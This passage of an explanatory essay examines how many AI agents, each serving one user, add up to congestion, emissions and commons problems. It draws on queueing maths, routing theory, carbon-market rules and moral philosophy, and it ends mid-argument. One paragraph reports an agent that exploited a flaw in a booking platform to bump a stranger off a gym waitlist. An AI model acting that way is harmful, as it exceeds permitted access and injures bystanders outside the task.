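# Aggregate externalities from millions of AI agents each acting for one user

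## What is an aggregate externality, and what changes when AI agents make the choices?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions, such as booking a flight or filing a form, for a person or an organisation. The person it acts for is its user. Suppose a user tells an agent to book a table at a restaurant that releases its reservations at midnight. The agent reloads the booking page once a second, sending 600 requests in ten minutes. A commercial web server handles these without strain, and nobody else is noticeably worse off. Now suppose 100,000 agents do the same in the same ten minutes. The restaurant has no more tables than before, but the server receives 100,000 requests a second. Pages load slowly or not at all, the booking company pays for extra capacity, and diners who try to book by hand cannot get a table.

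The same thing happens more slowly with flights. An agent told to find the cheapest fare may pick a route with a stop, which usually burns more fuel per passenger than a direct one. The user saves money, and the extra carbon dioxide from one booking is too little to notice, but millions of such bookings add up to a noticeable amount.

Economists call effects of this kind externalities. An externality is a harm or benefit to people who had no part in a choice, where the chooser neither pays for the harm nor receives the benefit. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) illustrates the idea with a recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen cars over a possible brake fault. A brake failure could injure the people in the car, but also pedestrians and other drivers who never bought one. Companies tend to spend too little on protecting these outsiders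 because they don't bear the cost of harming them. A user with an agent is in the same position. The 600 requests cost the user nothing, so the user has no reason to ask for fewer.

Many externalities fall on a commons, a resource that many people can use, that is hard to keep them from using, and that becomes depleted or crowded with use. The atmosphere and public roads are examples. A booking page is only partly a commons, since its owner can block visitors, at some expense. When many people acting in their own interest degrade such a resource, the result is commonly called a *tragedy of the commons*, after a 1968 essay by the ecologist Garrett Hardin. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) applies the term to AI systems that each optimise against an environment that the others are changing at the same time.

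An aggregate externality is the total external effect of many choices, each of which may be negligible alone, so a reviewer could read every agent's log and find nothing to object to. Misconduct by a single agent is different. TechSpot's *Uber, DoorDash, and Airbnb reveal how few people are actually using AI* (2026) describes an Australian user who asked an agent to book a gym class. The agent exploited a weakness in the booking platform's software to remove the person at the top of the waiting list and put its user there instead. This harmed one identifiable person outside the transaction, and anyone who read the agent's log would object to it.

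### Real costs and price effects

Effects on bystanders that work only through prices need separate treatment. If a million agents discover the same cheap hotel, its price may rise from £80 to £100. A traveller who would have stayed there anyway then pays the hotel £20 more. Economists call this a pecuniary externality. In a competitive market it moves money from one party to another without destroying anything of value, so counting the traveller's loss but not the hotel's gain would overstate the total harm.

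When a booked table sits empty, the restaurant loses revenue and nobody gets the dinner. Resy, a booking platform, reports in *What Restaurant Operators Wish You Knew About Reservation Fraud* that the no-show rate of bots and brokers is four times that of its users in general. Those are mostly resellers, who may fail to sell the tables they book, whereas a diner's own agent books for someone who wants to eat. The agent may still do the same damage if it books three restaurants to keep its user's options open and cancels two late.

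The line is less clear than the hotel example suggests. Where a seller has market power, or where people cannot insure against a loss, a change in price can cause real waste. It can also be unfair if people without agents pay more, but that unfairness is a separate problem from waste and needs separate evidence.

### The total-effect identity

The size of an aggregate externality follows from three quantities:

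**total effect = number of agents × decisions per agent × average added effect per decision**

If 100 million agents each make five decisions a day, and each decision adds 2 grams of carbon dioxide, then each agent adds 10 grams a day, less than a petrol car emits in a hundred metres. Together they add 1,000 tonnes a day, or 365,000 tonnes a year. Whether that is large depends on the comparison. It is roughly what 80,000 American cars emit in a year, and about a thousandth of one per cent of the world's annual emissions from fossil fuels.

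The inputs here are illustrative, but the identity is true by definition, since a count multiplied by an average always gives a total. The identity can show where a dispute lies without settling it, and most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as *added*. The added effect is the difference from the counterfactual baseline, which is what would have happened without the agent. If a user would have booked the same flight by hand, the flight's emissions are the same either way, and the agent adds only the emissions from its computing. If four of the five daily decisions repeat what the user would have done and add nothing, the total drops from 1,000 tonnes a day to 200. The added effect can also be negative, as when an agent promptly cancels a restaurant booking that its user would have forgotten.

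The average can also change with the number of agents. An extra request to an idle server barely affects anyone else, while the same request to a server near its limit delays everyone in the queue. The marginal external cost, meaning the harm one more use does to everyone else, therefore depends on how many others are using the resource. An average measured with ten agents may be badly wrong for ten million.

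### People who cannot object

When the agents stop reloading the booking page, the harm ends within minutes, and the people affected can complain, ban bots or start charging a deposit. But a sizeable share of each tonne of carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries and keeps warming the planet, so part of the harm from a flight in 2026 falls on people born in 2080 or 2180. They had no part in the choice to fly, so this harm is clearly an externality.

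Every usual defence against an externality requires the people harmed to be present, so that they can bargain, sue, vote or take their custom elsewhere. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that the law can make an actor bear the cost of a harm only if the harm can be traced to that actor, which is already difficult when millions of agents each contribute a tiny part of it. Harm to people not yet born also has no claimant. Somebody now alive must speak for them, and that person bears the burden of restraint but gets none of the benefit.

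### What delegation may change

People were crowding roads and overfishing seas long before AI. The case for treating agents separately is that delegation may change the terms of the identity in several ways.

Volume may rise, because asking an agent takes less effort than doing the task. Speed can rise too. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) note in *Virtual Agent Economies* that autonomous systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant, too fast for a person to supervise as they happen. Institutions may be slower still, since a policy change that takes an organisation months can take an AI system days, as *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* points out. An agent is also persistent, and will reload a page all night or keep repeating a mistake if nothing stops it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* compares an agent with a clerk who misreads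 one page and makes one bad order, whereas the agent keeps making bad orders until someone corrects the page or stops the agent.

Agents may also make similar choices, because many of them run on the same few models. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) raises the possibility that agents with a common model read a shared message the same way, in which case decisions that look separate would be linked. Finally, delegation may remove some of the restraints on people's behavior. A person who calls a restaurant for the tenth time gets tired, feels foolish, and may be remembered by the staff, while an agent doesn't tire and the staff may never learn whose agent it was.

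Some of these claims are better supported than others. Software is certainly fast and does not tire, although a developer can cap how often an agent retries. The predicted rise in volume is an assumption, and a doubtful one for some tasks. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, says most people take about 50 seconds to book a ride, which leaves little effort for an agent to save. It is easy to establish that agents use similar models, but whether they make similar choices needs to be tested, because users want different things and tell their agents so. The claim that shame and reputation will no longer restrain behavior is also an assumption. Developers could train agents to hold back, and a restaurant that knows whose agent is calling can still hold the user to account.

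### An early warning and an early hope

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a long study mostly by researchers at Google, gave a clear early statement of the worry about lost restraint. It considered what would happen if whole populations had assistants that served their users faithfully. The concern was the collective action problem, in which everyone does best if all cooperate, but each person gains by defecting while the others cooperate.

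Law settles some of these problems, such as whether to pay for goods in a shop, and developers can build the rule into an assistant. Many others have no such rule, such as whether to buy a ticket to the neighbourhood fireworks when the view from the street is perfectly good. People settle these through norms that shift with what others do, and no list of constraints drawn up in advance would cover them. If an assistant considers only its user's interests, defection may seem rational. Widespread use of such assistants would therefore give many people a powerful way to pursue self-interest without the social norms and reputational incentives that usually curb it. Gabriel and colleagues give the precedent of ticket-buying software, which bought seats in bulk for resale at the expense of ordinary buyers.

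They also saw ways assistants could help. Users might volunteer information so that linked assistants could route cars around congestion or run household appliances when green electricity is plentiful. Assistants might also mediate, helping groups agree on public investment or gather enough cooperators to start a joint effort.

In 2024 both the warning and the hope were conceptual, and rested on analogies with older software and on experiments with people. The hope depends on a stronger assumption, because users would have to accept an assistant that sometimes sends them by a slower route when a rival product would not, while the warning depends only on assistants doing what their users ask. Unless everyone gains from mediation or a rule binds all the providers, some users have a reason to switch to the rival, which is the same conflict between individual and collective interest that mediation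 is meant to solve.

Later work makes the same diagnosis. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, start from the premise that competent agents acting rationally for their users can still produce poor results for the group. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) holds that nobody can reliably infer how a population will behave from how its members behave.

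Tomašev and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, consider markets rather than single dilemmas. They classify "sandbox economies", in which agents trade with one another, along two dimensions. An agent economy may be intentional, if someone designs it, or emergent, if it grows out of widespread adoption. It may also be impermeable, meaning sealed off from the human economy, or permeable, so that trouble in one spreads to the other. They think the world is heading for a vast agent economy that is emergent and highly permeable. They acknowledge that a fully permeable one would amount to agents taking part in the existing economy. No single actor controls how permeable the boundary is, so changing it is itself a collective action problem.

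Their example of two holidaymakers shows what a designed market might do. Two assistants try to book the same room for the same date. One yields in exchange for a payment in virtual currency, which it later spends on something its user cares about more. The payment removes the externality between the two users by making the winner pay for taking the room. It doesn't help a traveller who has no agent in the market, or anyone affected by the flight to the hotel.

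### How widely people use agents in late 2026

Millions of agents are already in use. Meta launched a personal agent, Muse, on September 8, 2026, and within weeks more than 3 million people were prompting it at least once a week, according to company data in The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. The agent platform of the Chinese company DeepSeek grew from about 271,000 daily users at the end of September to 1.54 million by early November, according to Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek's AI Agent Platform Hits 1.54 Million Daily Users* (2026). The 100 million agents in the worked example are still a projection for products like these.

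Purchases are far rarer. TechSpot reports that agents placed four rides and 500 food orders on Uber in the week of Halloween, out of about 320 million trips and orders, or fewer than two in a million. DoorDash counted several hundred agent orders in all, and Airbnb called its own number negligible. Restaurants are an exception. EconoTimes' *OpenTable’s ChatGPT Integration Accounted for 190,000 Seated Covers in September* (2026) reports that 190,000 diners were seated after booking through OpenAI's chatbot in the service's first full month. Many of them would presumably have eaten out anyway, so the added effect is smaller than the count.

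Sales figures also leave out most of what agents do online. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the security firm HUMAN found 85% of agent requests in October went to product and search pages. Meta and OpenAI accounted for 89% of all agent requests, and Muse alone for 59%. Agents evidently browse much more than they buy, so the costs of browsing, such as server load and staff time, may appear well before any costs of buying. Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026) reports that British restaurateurs were already complaining about automated reservation requests when Muse reached the UK in November. Measuring the cost to restaurants would require counting the extra requests and the tables left empty because of them.

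## When do negligible effects add up, and when do they not?

Whether the average in the total-effect identity still holds at a larger scale depends on how harm grows with use. Harm may rise in proportion to use, rise faster than use, stay at zero until use passes a threshold, or build up over decades. Many real cases combine these patterns.

### Proportional harm

If each of *n* uses does the same harm *c*, then

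**total harm = c × n**

and the millionth use does as much harm as the first. Carbon dioxide behaves almost exactly like this at the scale of one user. The planet warms by about 0.45°C for each trillion tonnes that people emit, so the 365,000 tonnes a year in the earlier worked example would warm it by about 0.00000016°C. One user's share of that is 3.65 kilograms, with a hundred-millionth of the effect. No thermometer could detect either, but ten times as many agents would still cause ten times the warming.

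A third degree of warming probably does more damage than the first, so damage plotted against emissions is a curve. But any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. If a group of agents emits a thousandth of one per cent of the world's total, it is safe to estimate the group's damage by multiplying one agent's damage by the number of agents. It would stop being safe if agents came to account for a noticeable share of world emissions.

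### Convex harm and marginal external cost

Queues, roads and power grids behave differently. Let *x* be the amount of use and *l(x)* the delay that each user suffers at that level. The total delay is *x × l(x)*, and calculus gives the effect of adding one more user:

**added delay = l(x) + x × l′(x)**

Here *l′(x)* is the rate at which each user's delay grows as use grows. *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) explains that the first term, *l(x)*, is the newcomer's own delay, and the second, *x × l′(x)*, is the total delay the newcomer adds for the people already there. The second term is the marginal external cost, which a user who cares only about personal delay ignores.

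If a server can handle 100 requests a second and receives *x* requests a second, the standard model of a single queue with random arrivals gives an average time of 1/(100 − *x*) seconds per request, including the wait. The marginal externality, which is the total delay one more request adds for the others, is therefore *x*/(100 − *x*)² seconds.

| Requests per second | Time each request takes | Delay one more request adds for others |
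|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| 90 | 0.1 seconds | 0.9 seconds |
| 99 | 1 second | 99 seconds |

At 99 requests a second, the sender of a request notices a one-second wait but adds a total of 99 seconds to other people's waits. Those seconds are spread over so many requests that nobody can tell who caused them. At 100 requests a second, the queue grows without limit. Real websites store copies of pages and reject excess traffic, so their figures differ, but delay rises steeply near capacity on almost any system.

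Electricity has the same feature. The heat lost in a power line rises with the square of the current, so doubling the current quadruples the loss. Grid operators also run their cheapest plants first and start the expensive ones only at peak times, so a kilowatt-hour costs more to supply at six in the evening than at three in the morning.

When harm is convex, timing can matter as much as volume. Suppose the server receives 90 requests a second for an hour and 10 a second for the next hour. Spreading the same requests evenly, at 50 a second, would cut total waiting time by almost four-fifths. An agent that can do a job at any time of night could therefore avoid most of the harm without dropping any requests, provided the other agents do not all pick the same quiet hour.

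### Pigou's two roads

Congestion can also come from people choosing badly between routes, even when the number of trips is fixed. The economist Arthur Pigou was probably the first to notice this, in 1920, according to *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017). In Pigou's example, drivers choose between a wide road that always takes one hour and a narrow road that takes *x* hours, where *x* is the share of drivers using it. If a quarter of the drivers use the narrow road, their trip takes 15 minutes.

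The narrow road is never slower than the wide one, so every driver who wants the quickest trip takes it. Then *x* is 1 and everybody spends an hour. If some drivers took the wide road instead, the average time would be

**(1 − x) × 1 + x × x = 1 − x + x²**

which is lowest when *x* is one half. Half the drivers then take an hour and half take 30 minutes, for an average of three-quarters of an hour. Selfish choice costs 1 and the best split costs 3/4, so the ratio between them is 4/3. Computer scientists call this ratio the price of anarchy.

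One half is the right share because a driver on the narrow road then spends half an hour and adds a total of half an hour to other people's trips, which is the marginal external cost. Together these equal the hour spent on the wide road. Nobody is worse off than under selfish choice, but the drivers on the wide road gain nothing, and any of them could save half an hour by switching. The best split therefore won't last without a toll or some other way to maintain it. An agent asked for the fastest route would correctly send its user down the narrow road.

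Roughgarden and Tardos proved that selfish routing takes at most 4/3 of the lowest possible total travel time if the delay on each road is a linear function of traffic, meaning a constant plus a multiple of the number of cars. This limit holds however large or complex the network is.

The proof builds the best routing in two steps. It first halves the selfish flow on every road. With linear delays, this is the best way to route half the traffic, and the total travel time is at least a quarter of the selfish total. The proof then adds back the other half of the traffic. Each added driver increases total travel time by at least as much as a driver spends under selfish routing, so this step adds at least half of the selfish total. The best routing therefore takes at least three-quarters of the total travel time of selfish routing.

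The guarantee fails when delay rises steeply with traffic. If the narrow road takes *x*¹⁰ hours instead of *x*, everyone still crowds onto it and spends an hour. Moving 21% of drivers to the wide road would cut the average to about 17 minutes, so selfish routing takes 3.5 times as long as the best routing. This ratio grows without bound as the power increases. For such roads, Roughgarden and Tardos offer only the weaker guarantee that selfish routing takes no longer in total than the best routing of twice as much traffic.

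Real cities may be far from the worst case. *When is selfish routing bad?* cites an upper estimate of 1.11 to 1.22 for the ratio in Singapore. But the ratio measures only the waste from choosing the wrong route, because the model assumes that every trip takes place whatever the delay. If agents lead people to take more trips or send more requests, they add congestion that the ratio doesn't count.

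### Thresholds

Some resources show little sign of trouble until use passes a critical level. In a standard model, a stock of *S* tonnes of fish regrows each year by

**growth = r × S × (1 − S/K)**

where *K* is the largest stock the water can support and *r* reflects how fast the fish breed. With *K* at 1,000 tonnes and *r* at 0.4, growth peaks at 100 tonnes a year, when the stock is at 500. If 90 boats each take a tonne a year from a full stock, it settles at about 660 tonnes and the fishing can go on indefinitely. If 110 boats do the same, they take more than the fish can ever replace, and the stock reaches zero in about 40 years. No boat in the larger fleet takes more than a boat in the smaller one. A coastal aquifer can fail in a similar way, when pumping draws in sea water and the wells turn salty.

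Below the threshold, even very many small effects may add up to no lasting harm. But people seldom know where the threshold lies. One more boat will usually make no difference but will very occasionally help cause a collapse, so philosophers disagree about whether the individual act can be wrong.

Agents could cross thresholds set by people as well as natural ones. A restaurant may tolerate a few automated bookings that nobody honours, but close its online booking page if there are too many. All its customers lose the page at once, including those who never used an agent.

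### Harm that accumulates

How long an effect lasts also changes the total. If people add an amount *e* in each period, and a fraction *d* of the existing stock disappears in each period, then

**next period's stock = (1 − d) × current stock + e**

and the stock levels off at *e/d*. Suppose that agents emit 1,000 tonnes a day of a gas, half of which disappears each day. The stock never exceeds 2,000 tonnes. If only 1% disappears each year, the stock passes 14 million tonnes after 50 years and is still growing. When the agents stop, the short-lived gas is practically gone in two weeks, while the long-lived one takes 69 years to fall by half. Carbon dioxide has no single rate of decay, but it is much closer to the second case.

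When the harm is a queue, a booking company can wait until its site slows down, then find the cause and block it, and it loses an evening's business at worst. Waiting for visible damage works poorly when the harm accumulates as a stock, because by then most of the harm is already in place and stopping does not undo it.

### The commons

Economists worked out the theory of overuse by studying fisheries. In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, Gordon (1954) argued that overfishing happens because the sea's resources "yield no economic rent". Rent is what a resource earns beyond the cost of using it. The owner of a lake would limit the number of boats to protect that surplus, but nobody owns the open sea, so new boats keep arriving until they have eliminated it.

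Suppose a boat costs £20,000 a year to run and earns £100,000 minus £1,000 for every boat in the fleet. Owners keep joining until there are 80 boats, when each earns £20,000 and makes no profit. With 40 boats, each would earn £60,000 and the fleet would make £1.6 million in profit. The larger fleet costs twice as much to run and brings in a third less. One more boat would reduce the other 80 owners' earnings by £1,000 each, or £80,000 in total, but its owner does not pay for that loss.

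The same reasoning applies to a restaurant that releases 40 good tables at midnight. If an agent's tenth reload of the booking page slightly improves its chances, so does its hundredth, and rival agents can reload just as often. Competing for the tables becomes more expensive, mostly for the booking company, while the number of tables stays at 40.

Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) note that scholars usually credit Gordon and another economist, Anthony Scott, with the first statement of this theory. *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968), the essay that made the theory famous, mentions neither. Hardin imagines a pasture open to all, where each herdsman decides whether to add one more animal. The herdsman receives all the proceeds from the animal, a gain of nearly +1, but shares the damage from overgrazing with everyone else, so his own loss is only a fraction of −1. Every herdsman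 reasons the same way and keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined.

Hardin saw pollution as the same problem in reverse, with people putting something into the commons instead of taking it out. Fences and property rights can protect a pasture but are little use for air or flowing water, so protecting those would require laws or taxes. Hardin called this remedy "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon".

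The harm done by adding an animal to a shared pasture depends on how full the pasture is. Hardin allows that open grazing may work for centuries while war, poaching and disease keep the herds small, because an extra animal on a half-empty pasture does almost no harm to the other herders. In a later article, Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin specified that only an "unmanaged commons" ends in ruin. This qualification matters because many commons have managers.

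The political scientist Elinor Ostrom gathered much of the evidence for this. She and her colleagues screened more than 500 case studies and coded those with enough detail to compare. Of 25 irrigation systems that farmers ran themselves, 18 performed well. Of 44 groups of inshore fishers, 33 had informal rules about who could fish where, and 11 had no organisation. The rules varied so much that Ostrom gave up looking for one that always worked. But the arrangements that lasted tended to share features such as clear boundaries, monitors who answered to the users, penalties that began small and rose with repeated offences, and a cheap way to settle disputes.

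In Elinor Ostrom's laboratory experiments, people sharing a resource earned more when they could talk face to face, even though nothing bound them to their promises. Eight people divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared one that paid less when the group overused it. The group would have earned the most by putting 36 tokens in total into the shared investment, but game theory predicted that it would put in 64. Without communication, groups put in even more than that. Groups that talked and then adopted their own system of fines reached 90% of the best possible result.

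The gloomy predictions held up best where people did not know one another and could not communicate. Agents working for strangers start in roughly that position, since an agent reloading a booking page may not know that others are doing the same. Developers could give agents a way to communicate, and a website can count requests more easily than a village can monitor its irrigation ditches. But members of Ostrom's successful groups expected to meet again and could change their own rules. Users of a booking page have no comparable arrangement unless someone sets one up.

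### Choices that would have happened anyway

All these patterns describe the harm from use, and an agent is responsible only for the use it adds. Suppose that agents book 1,000 flights, each of which emits 150 kilograms of carbon dioxide per passenger. Without agents, 900 of the users would have booked the same flight, 60 would have taken a direct one that emits 120 kilograms, and 40 would have stayed at home. The booked flights emit 150 tonnes in total, but the agents added only about a twentieth of that, or 7.8 tonnes (60 × 30 kilograms plus 40 × 150 kilograms).

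A log of bookings is enough to calculate the 150 tonnes but not the 7.8, because it doesn't record what users would have done without an agent. Comparing users with non-users is also unreliable, because keen travellers may adopt agents sooner. The most reliable method would be to give agents to a randomly chosen group and compare its travel with everyone else's.

### Emissions under a cap

Even a flight that would not otherwise have happened may leave total emissions unchanged. Under the European Union's Emissions Trading System, a company must hand over one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide it emits, and the EU limits the supply of allowances. If fewer people fly, airlines need fewer allowances, the price drops, and a factory or power station buys the allowances the airlines no longer need. Perino, Ritz and van Benthem (2019), in *Overlapping Climate Policies*, call this the "waterbed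 effect", because pushing emissions down in one place raises them in another. The rise offsets the entire cut under a fixed cap and none of it under a simple carbon tax. They analyse government policies, such as closing coal plants, but the same logic applies to any change in the demand for allowances.

A fixed cap also offsets increases in emissions. If agents led to flights that emitted an extra 100,000 tonnes, airlines would buy 100,000 more allowances, pushing up the price until other companies cut their emissions by the same amount. The climate would be no worse off, but those companies and their customers would bear the cost.

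This argument is correct for a fixed and binding cap, but real caps fall short of that in several ways, most obviously in coverage. Sandbag's *Putting a seat belt on allowance use* (2026), a brief from a climate campaign group, notes that since 2013 the EU cap has covered only flights within the EU, which leaves out a flight from Paris to New York. In July 2026 the European Commission proposed adding departing flights to places within 5,000 kilometres of the EU's centre, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes ETS reform to ease industry's decarbonization burden* (2026). New York is farther away than that, so flights there would still be excluded. Euronews' *International flights set to pay carbon costs under EU ETS review* (2026) reports that passengers on international routes would start to bear the cost in 2029.

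A cap may also be too high to constrain emissions. Sandbag (2016) argued that other emitters would not fully replace a tonne saved at that time, because emissions were already 10% or more below the cap and the market had a large surplus of allowances.

The EU has since made the supply of allowances depend partly on demand. When the surplus is large, a reserve withdraws part of it each year, and the EU cancels allowances in the reserve above a set limit. Over three years, the reserve would absorb about 56% of an unused allowance at the current rate of 24% a year, or about 32% at the 12% rate the Commission has proposed. This simple calculation ignores price changes, but it shows how a saving today can lower total emissions even under a cap.

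Timing can reverse the result. *Green Deal policies could raise emissions* explains that when companies expect to need fewer allowances in future, they save fewer now. The reserve then withdraws and cancels fewer allowances, so a promise to cut emissions later can increase total emissions. Perino and colleagues find the same for cuts that governments announce well in advance.

Finally, politicians set the cap and can change it. The cap now shrinks by 4.3% a year, and the rate is due to rise to 4.4% in 2028. Xinhua reports that the July proposal would slow the rate to 3.7% a year from 2031 and 1.7% from 2036. In November the EU softened its carbon market reform, according to Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026).

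More flying could add to the pressure for a looser cap. Aviation emitted 62 million tonnes under the system in 2024, more than twice its own carbon budget, and airlines covered the gap by buying allowances from other sectors. Sandbag argues that this raises the price for industry. An allowance costs about €80, while cutting a tonne by switching to synthetic fuel can cost as much as €500, so airlines have good reason to keep buying. If industry then lobbies successfully for more allowances, the extra flights will have raised emissions despite the cap. Nobody can say how likely that is for a given number of flights, so it is unsafe to count a capped flight as either harmless or fully harmful.

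### Capacity that grows with demand

The queue calculation was for a server with fixed capacity, but a booking company can often rent a second server within minutes. At 90 requests a second, doubling the capacity from 100 to 200 cuts the time per request from 0.1 seconds to less than 0.01. The harm is then a bill for the company instead of a delay for everyone, and it grows roughly in proportion to traffic. That bill is still an externality if agents generate the traffic and their users do not pay for it.

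Sometimes growth in demand helps other users. If a bus runs every 20 minutes, passengers who turn up at random wait ten minutes on average. If twice as many people ride and the operator doubles the service, the average wait drops to five minutes. Each new passenger has then helped the others a little.

A new lane shortens journeys at first, but this encourages people to drive more, and the extra traffic can use up much of the gain. New capacity can even lengthen journeys when the number of drivers stays the same. Roughgarden and Tardos illustrate this with a paradox discovered by the mathematician Dietrich Braess. Drivers have two routes to work, each made up of a wide road that always takes an hour and a narrow road that takes *x* hours, where *x* is the fraction of drivers using it. Half of them choose each route, so everyone spends an hour and a half. The city then builds a shortcut that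 links the two narrow roads and takes no time to drive. Every driver now uses both narrow roads, since neither can take more than an hour, and everyone spends two hours.

Some resources cannot expand at all, or cannot expand soon enough to help. A restaurant with 40 tables cannot add a little more seating for each new agent that tries to book, and rainfall limits how quickly an aquifer refills.

### The rebound effect

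Agents may also make some activities more efficient, which ought to reduce harm. The rebound effect is the part of an expected saving that people lose by using more of what has become cheaper or easier:

**rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)**

Suppose that a household uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year for heating, and an agent that controls the boiler can provide the same warmth with 8,000, an expected saving of 2,000. Because warmth is now cheaper, the household turns up the thermostat and uses 8,800. The actual saving is 1,200, so the rebound, which is the share of the expected saving that is lost, is 40%. If consumption went back to 10,000, the rebound would be 100%, and above that the household would use more energy than it did before the agent. The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that this had happened with coal, because better steam engines made coal worth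 using in more places.

Rebound has some benefit, since the household gets a warmer home. It can also take the form of energy use outside the home, for example if the family spends its heating savings on a flight, and a meter on the boiler would not record that.

The most important saving from agents may be in users' effort. A person who compares three insurers by hand might ask an agent to compare 300, and even if the agent handled each one very efficiently, it could send far more requests in total. Suppose that agents need half as many page loads per booking as people do, but users make three times as many bookings because booking is easier. On a server with a capacity of 100 requests a second, traffic would rise by half, from 60 requests a second to 90. Each request would take four times as long, and the delay that one more request causes for other people would be 24 times as great.

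## Can a choice be wrong if it makes no noticeable difference?

An agent that sends one more request to a busy server may add a total of a minute and a half to other people's waits, with each person's share too small to notice. An economist can add up the shares and propose a charge. It is harder to say whether the user has done anything wrong. Moral philosophers have argued about this kind of question since the 1970s, mostly using examples about lunch, torture and cars.

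### Bandits and torturers

Jonathan Glover posed the problem in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. A hundred bandits raid a village where 100 people are eating lunch, and each bandit steals one lunch. A week later they return, feeling guilty. They notice that every lunch consists of 100 baked beans, and that nobody gets enough pleasure from a single bean to miss it. So each bandit takes one bean from each plate, and they leave "pleased to have done no harm" (reprinted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting*, 2013). The villagers have lost all 10,000 beans and are as hungry as they were the week before.

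Glover answered by dividing the harm among the acts that produced it and counting each act as a fraction of the harm instead of as zero. He called this the principle of divisibility. Each bandit took 100 beans and so did one lunch's worth of harm, however many plates the beans came from. The principle covers harms that build up gradually, but not elections, where votes beyond a majority change nothing. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019), a set of notes from an ethics course, records one student's doubt that a fraction of the harm is always enough to make an act wrong. A bandit's fraction is a whole lunch, but a driver in Los Angeles may add too little to the smog for the driving to be wrong.

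Parfit (1984) gives a harsher version of the example in *Reasons and Persons*. In the "Bad Old Days", each of 1,000 torturers has one victim and turns a switch 1,000 times on that victim's machine. The victim can't feel the difference any single turn makes, but together the turns cause severe pain. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the 1,000 machines. The victims suffer exactly as before, but no torturer has made anyone's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit calls them the Harmless Torturers.

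If effects that nobody could notice cannot make an act wrong, none of the torturers acts wrongly. Parfit thought this absurd and called the belief behind it a mistake in moral mathematics. He gave two possible explanations of why each torturer acts wrongly. Each may add a very small amount of pain to 1,000 people, which adds up to as much pain as severely torturing one person. Or, if pain too slight to notice isn't pain at all, each acts wrongly as a member of a group that together inflicts great suffering.

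Parfit himself believed in imperceptible pain, and argued for it with an example. A thousand wounded men lie thirsty in a desert, and a thousand people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart that will supply all the men equally. Each pint gives each man a thousandth of a pint. Suppose that once the men have a tenth of a pint each, they can't feel the difference another thousandth makes. If a difference they can't feel doesn't ease their thirst, then their thirst is as bad after 101 pints as after 100, as bad after 102 as after 101, and so on up to 1,000. A full pint would then relieve a man no better than a tenth of a pint, which is plainly false. Either thirst can ease by an amount too small to notice, or "at least as bad as" does not carry over from one step to the next. Either way, nobody can dismiss a contribution just because its effect is too small to feel.

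Some of Parfit's examples don't depend on this argument. A commuter who drives instead of taking the bus may save a few minutes while delaying 1,000 other people by two seconds each. Each delay is measurable, and together they add up to about 33 minutes. Most people would call two seconds trivial, so most drive, and everybody spends a long time in traffic.

Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, shows why the harder cases are so stubborn. They bring together four claims that each look reasonable but cannot all be true:

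- Whether an act is wrong depends only on its own consequences, with everybody else's acts held fixed.
- An act is wrong only if it can be expected to cause harm that somebody experiences.
- Many acts can together cause harm that people feel, even though no single act changes what anyone feels.
- Contributing to such a harm is wrong.

Glover rejects the claim that only felt harm counts. Parfit, by appealing to groups, rejects the claim that each act should be judged with the others held fixed. Other philosophers accept both claims and conclude that contributing isn't wrong.

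### In defence of the Sunday drive

The best-known denial is Sinnott-Armstrong's *It's Not My Fault* (2005). Sinnott-Armstrong goes through the moral principles that might forbid driving a gas-guzzling car just for fun on a sunny Sunday afternoon, and finds no defensible one that obliges individuals to cut their emissions. The duty not to cause harm is the obvious candidate, but the drive is neither necessary for climate change, which will happen anyway, nor sufficient to cause it. Sinnott-Armstrong compares the drive to emptying a quart of water into a river that is about to flood because of torrential rain, where nobody would say that the quart caused the flood.

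Sinnott-Armstrong denies only that the driver breaks a moral obligation. According to a teaching outline from the College of Charleston, he concedes that not driving may be morally better and that people who regularly waste fuel should perhaps feel ashamed of it. He thinks the obligation to act on climate change falls mainly on governments, and that citizens should press them to act.

Baylor Johnson reached a similar position in a different way in *Ethical Obligations in a Tragedy of the Commons* (2003). Johnson argues that the only reason to hold back from using a commons is to prevent its ruin, so the reason no longer applies if one person's restraint can't prevent it. In the overfished water described earlier, 110 boats each take a tonne a year from a stock that can replace at most 100 tonnes. If one conscientious owner stays in port, the other 109 boats still exhaust the stock, only a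 little later. At least ten boats would have to stop fishing to prevent that. Johnson therefore thinks the owner's duty is to work for a collective agreement and to keep to it once it exists.

This is the strongest version of the denial, because Johnson doesn't need to claim that small effects are unreal. But how well it works depends on whether someone else takes what the restrained person gives up. If an agent gives up a scarce restaurant table, another agent takes it and the competition goes on as before, so unilateral restraint achieves almost nothing. Restraint does relieve the queue a little when an agent stops reloading the booking page, because no rival sends its 600 requests in its place.

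### A small chance of a large harm

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, accepts that most individual acts in these cases do nothing and argues that they are still wrong to perform. In many cases the harm has a trigger. Most acts make no difference, but one makes all the difference, and nobody knows in advance which one it will be. What matters is then the expected harm:

**expected harm = chance of triggering the harm × size of the harm**

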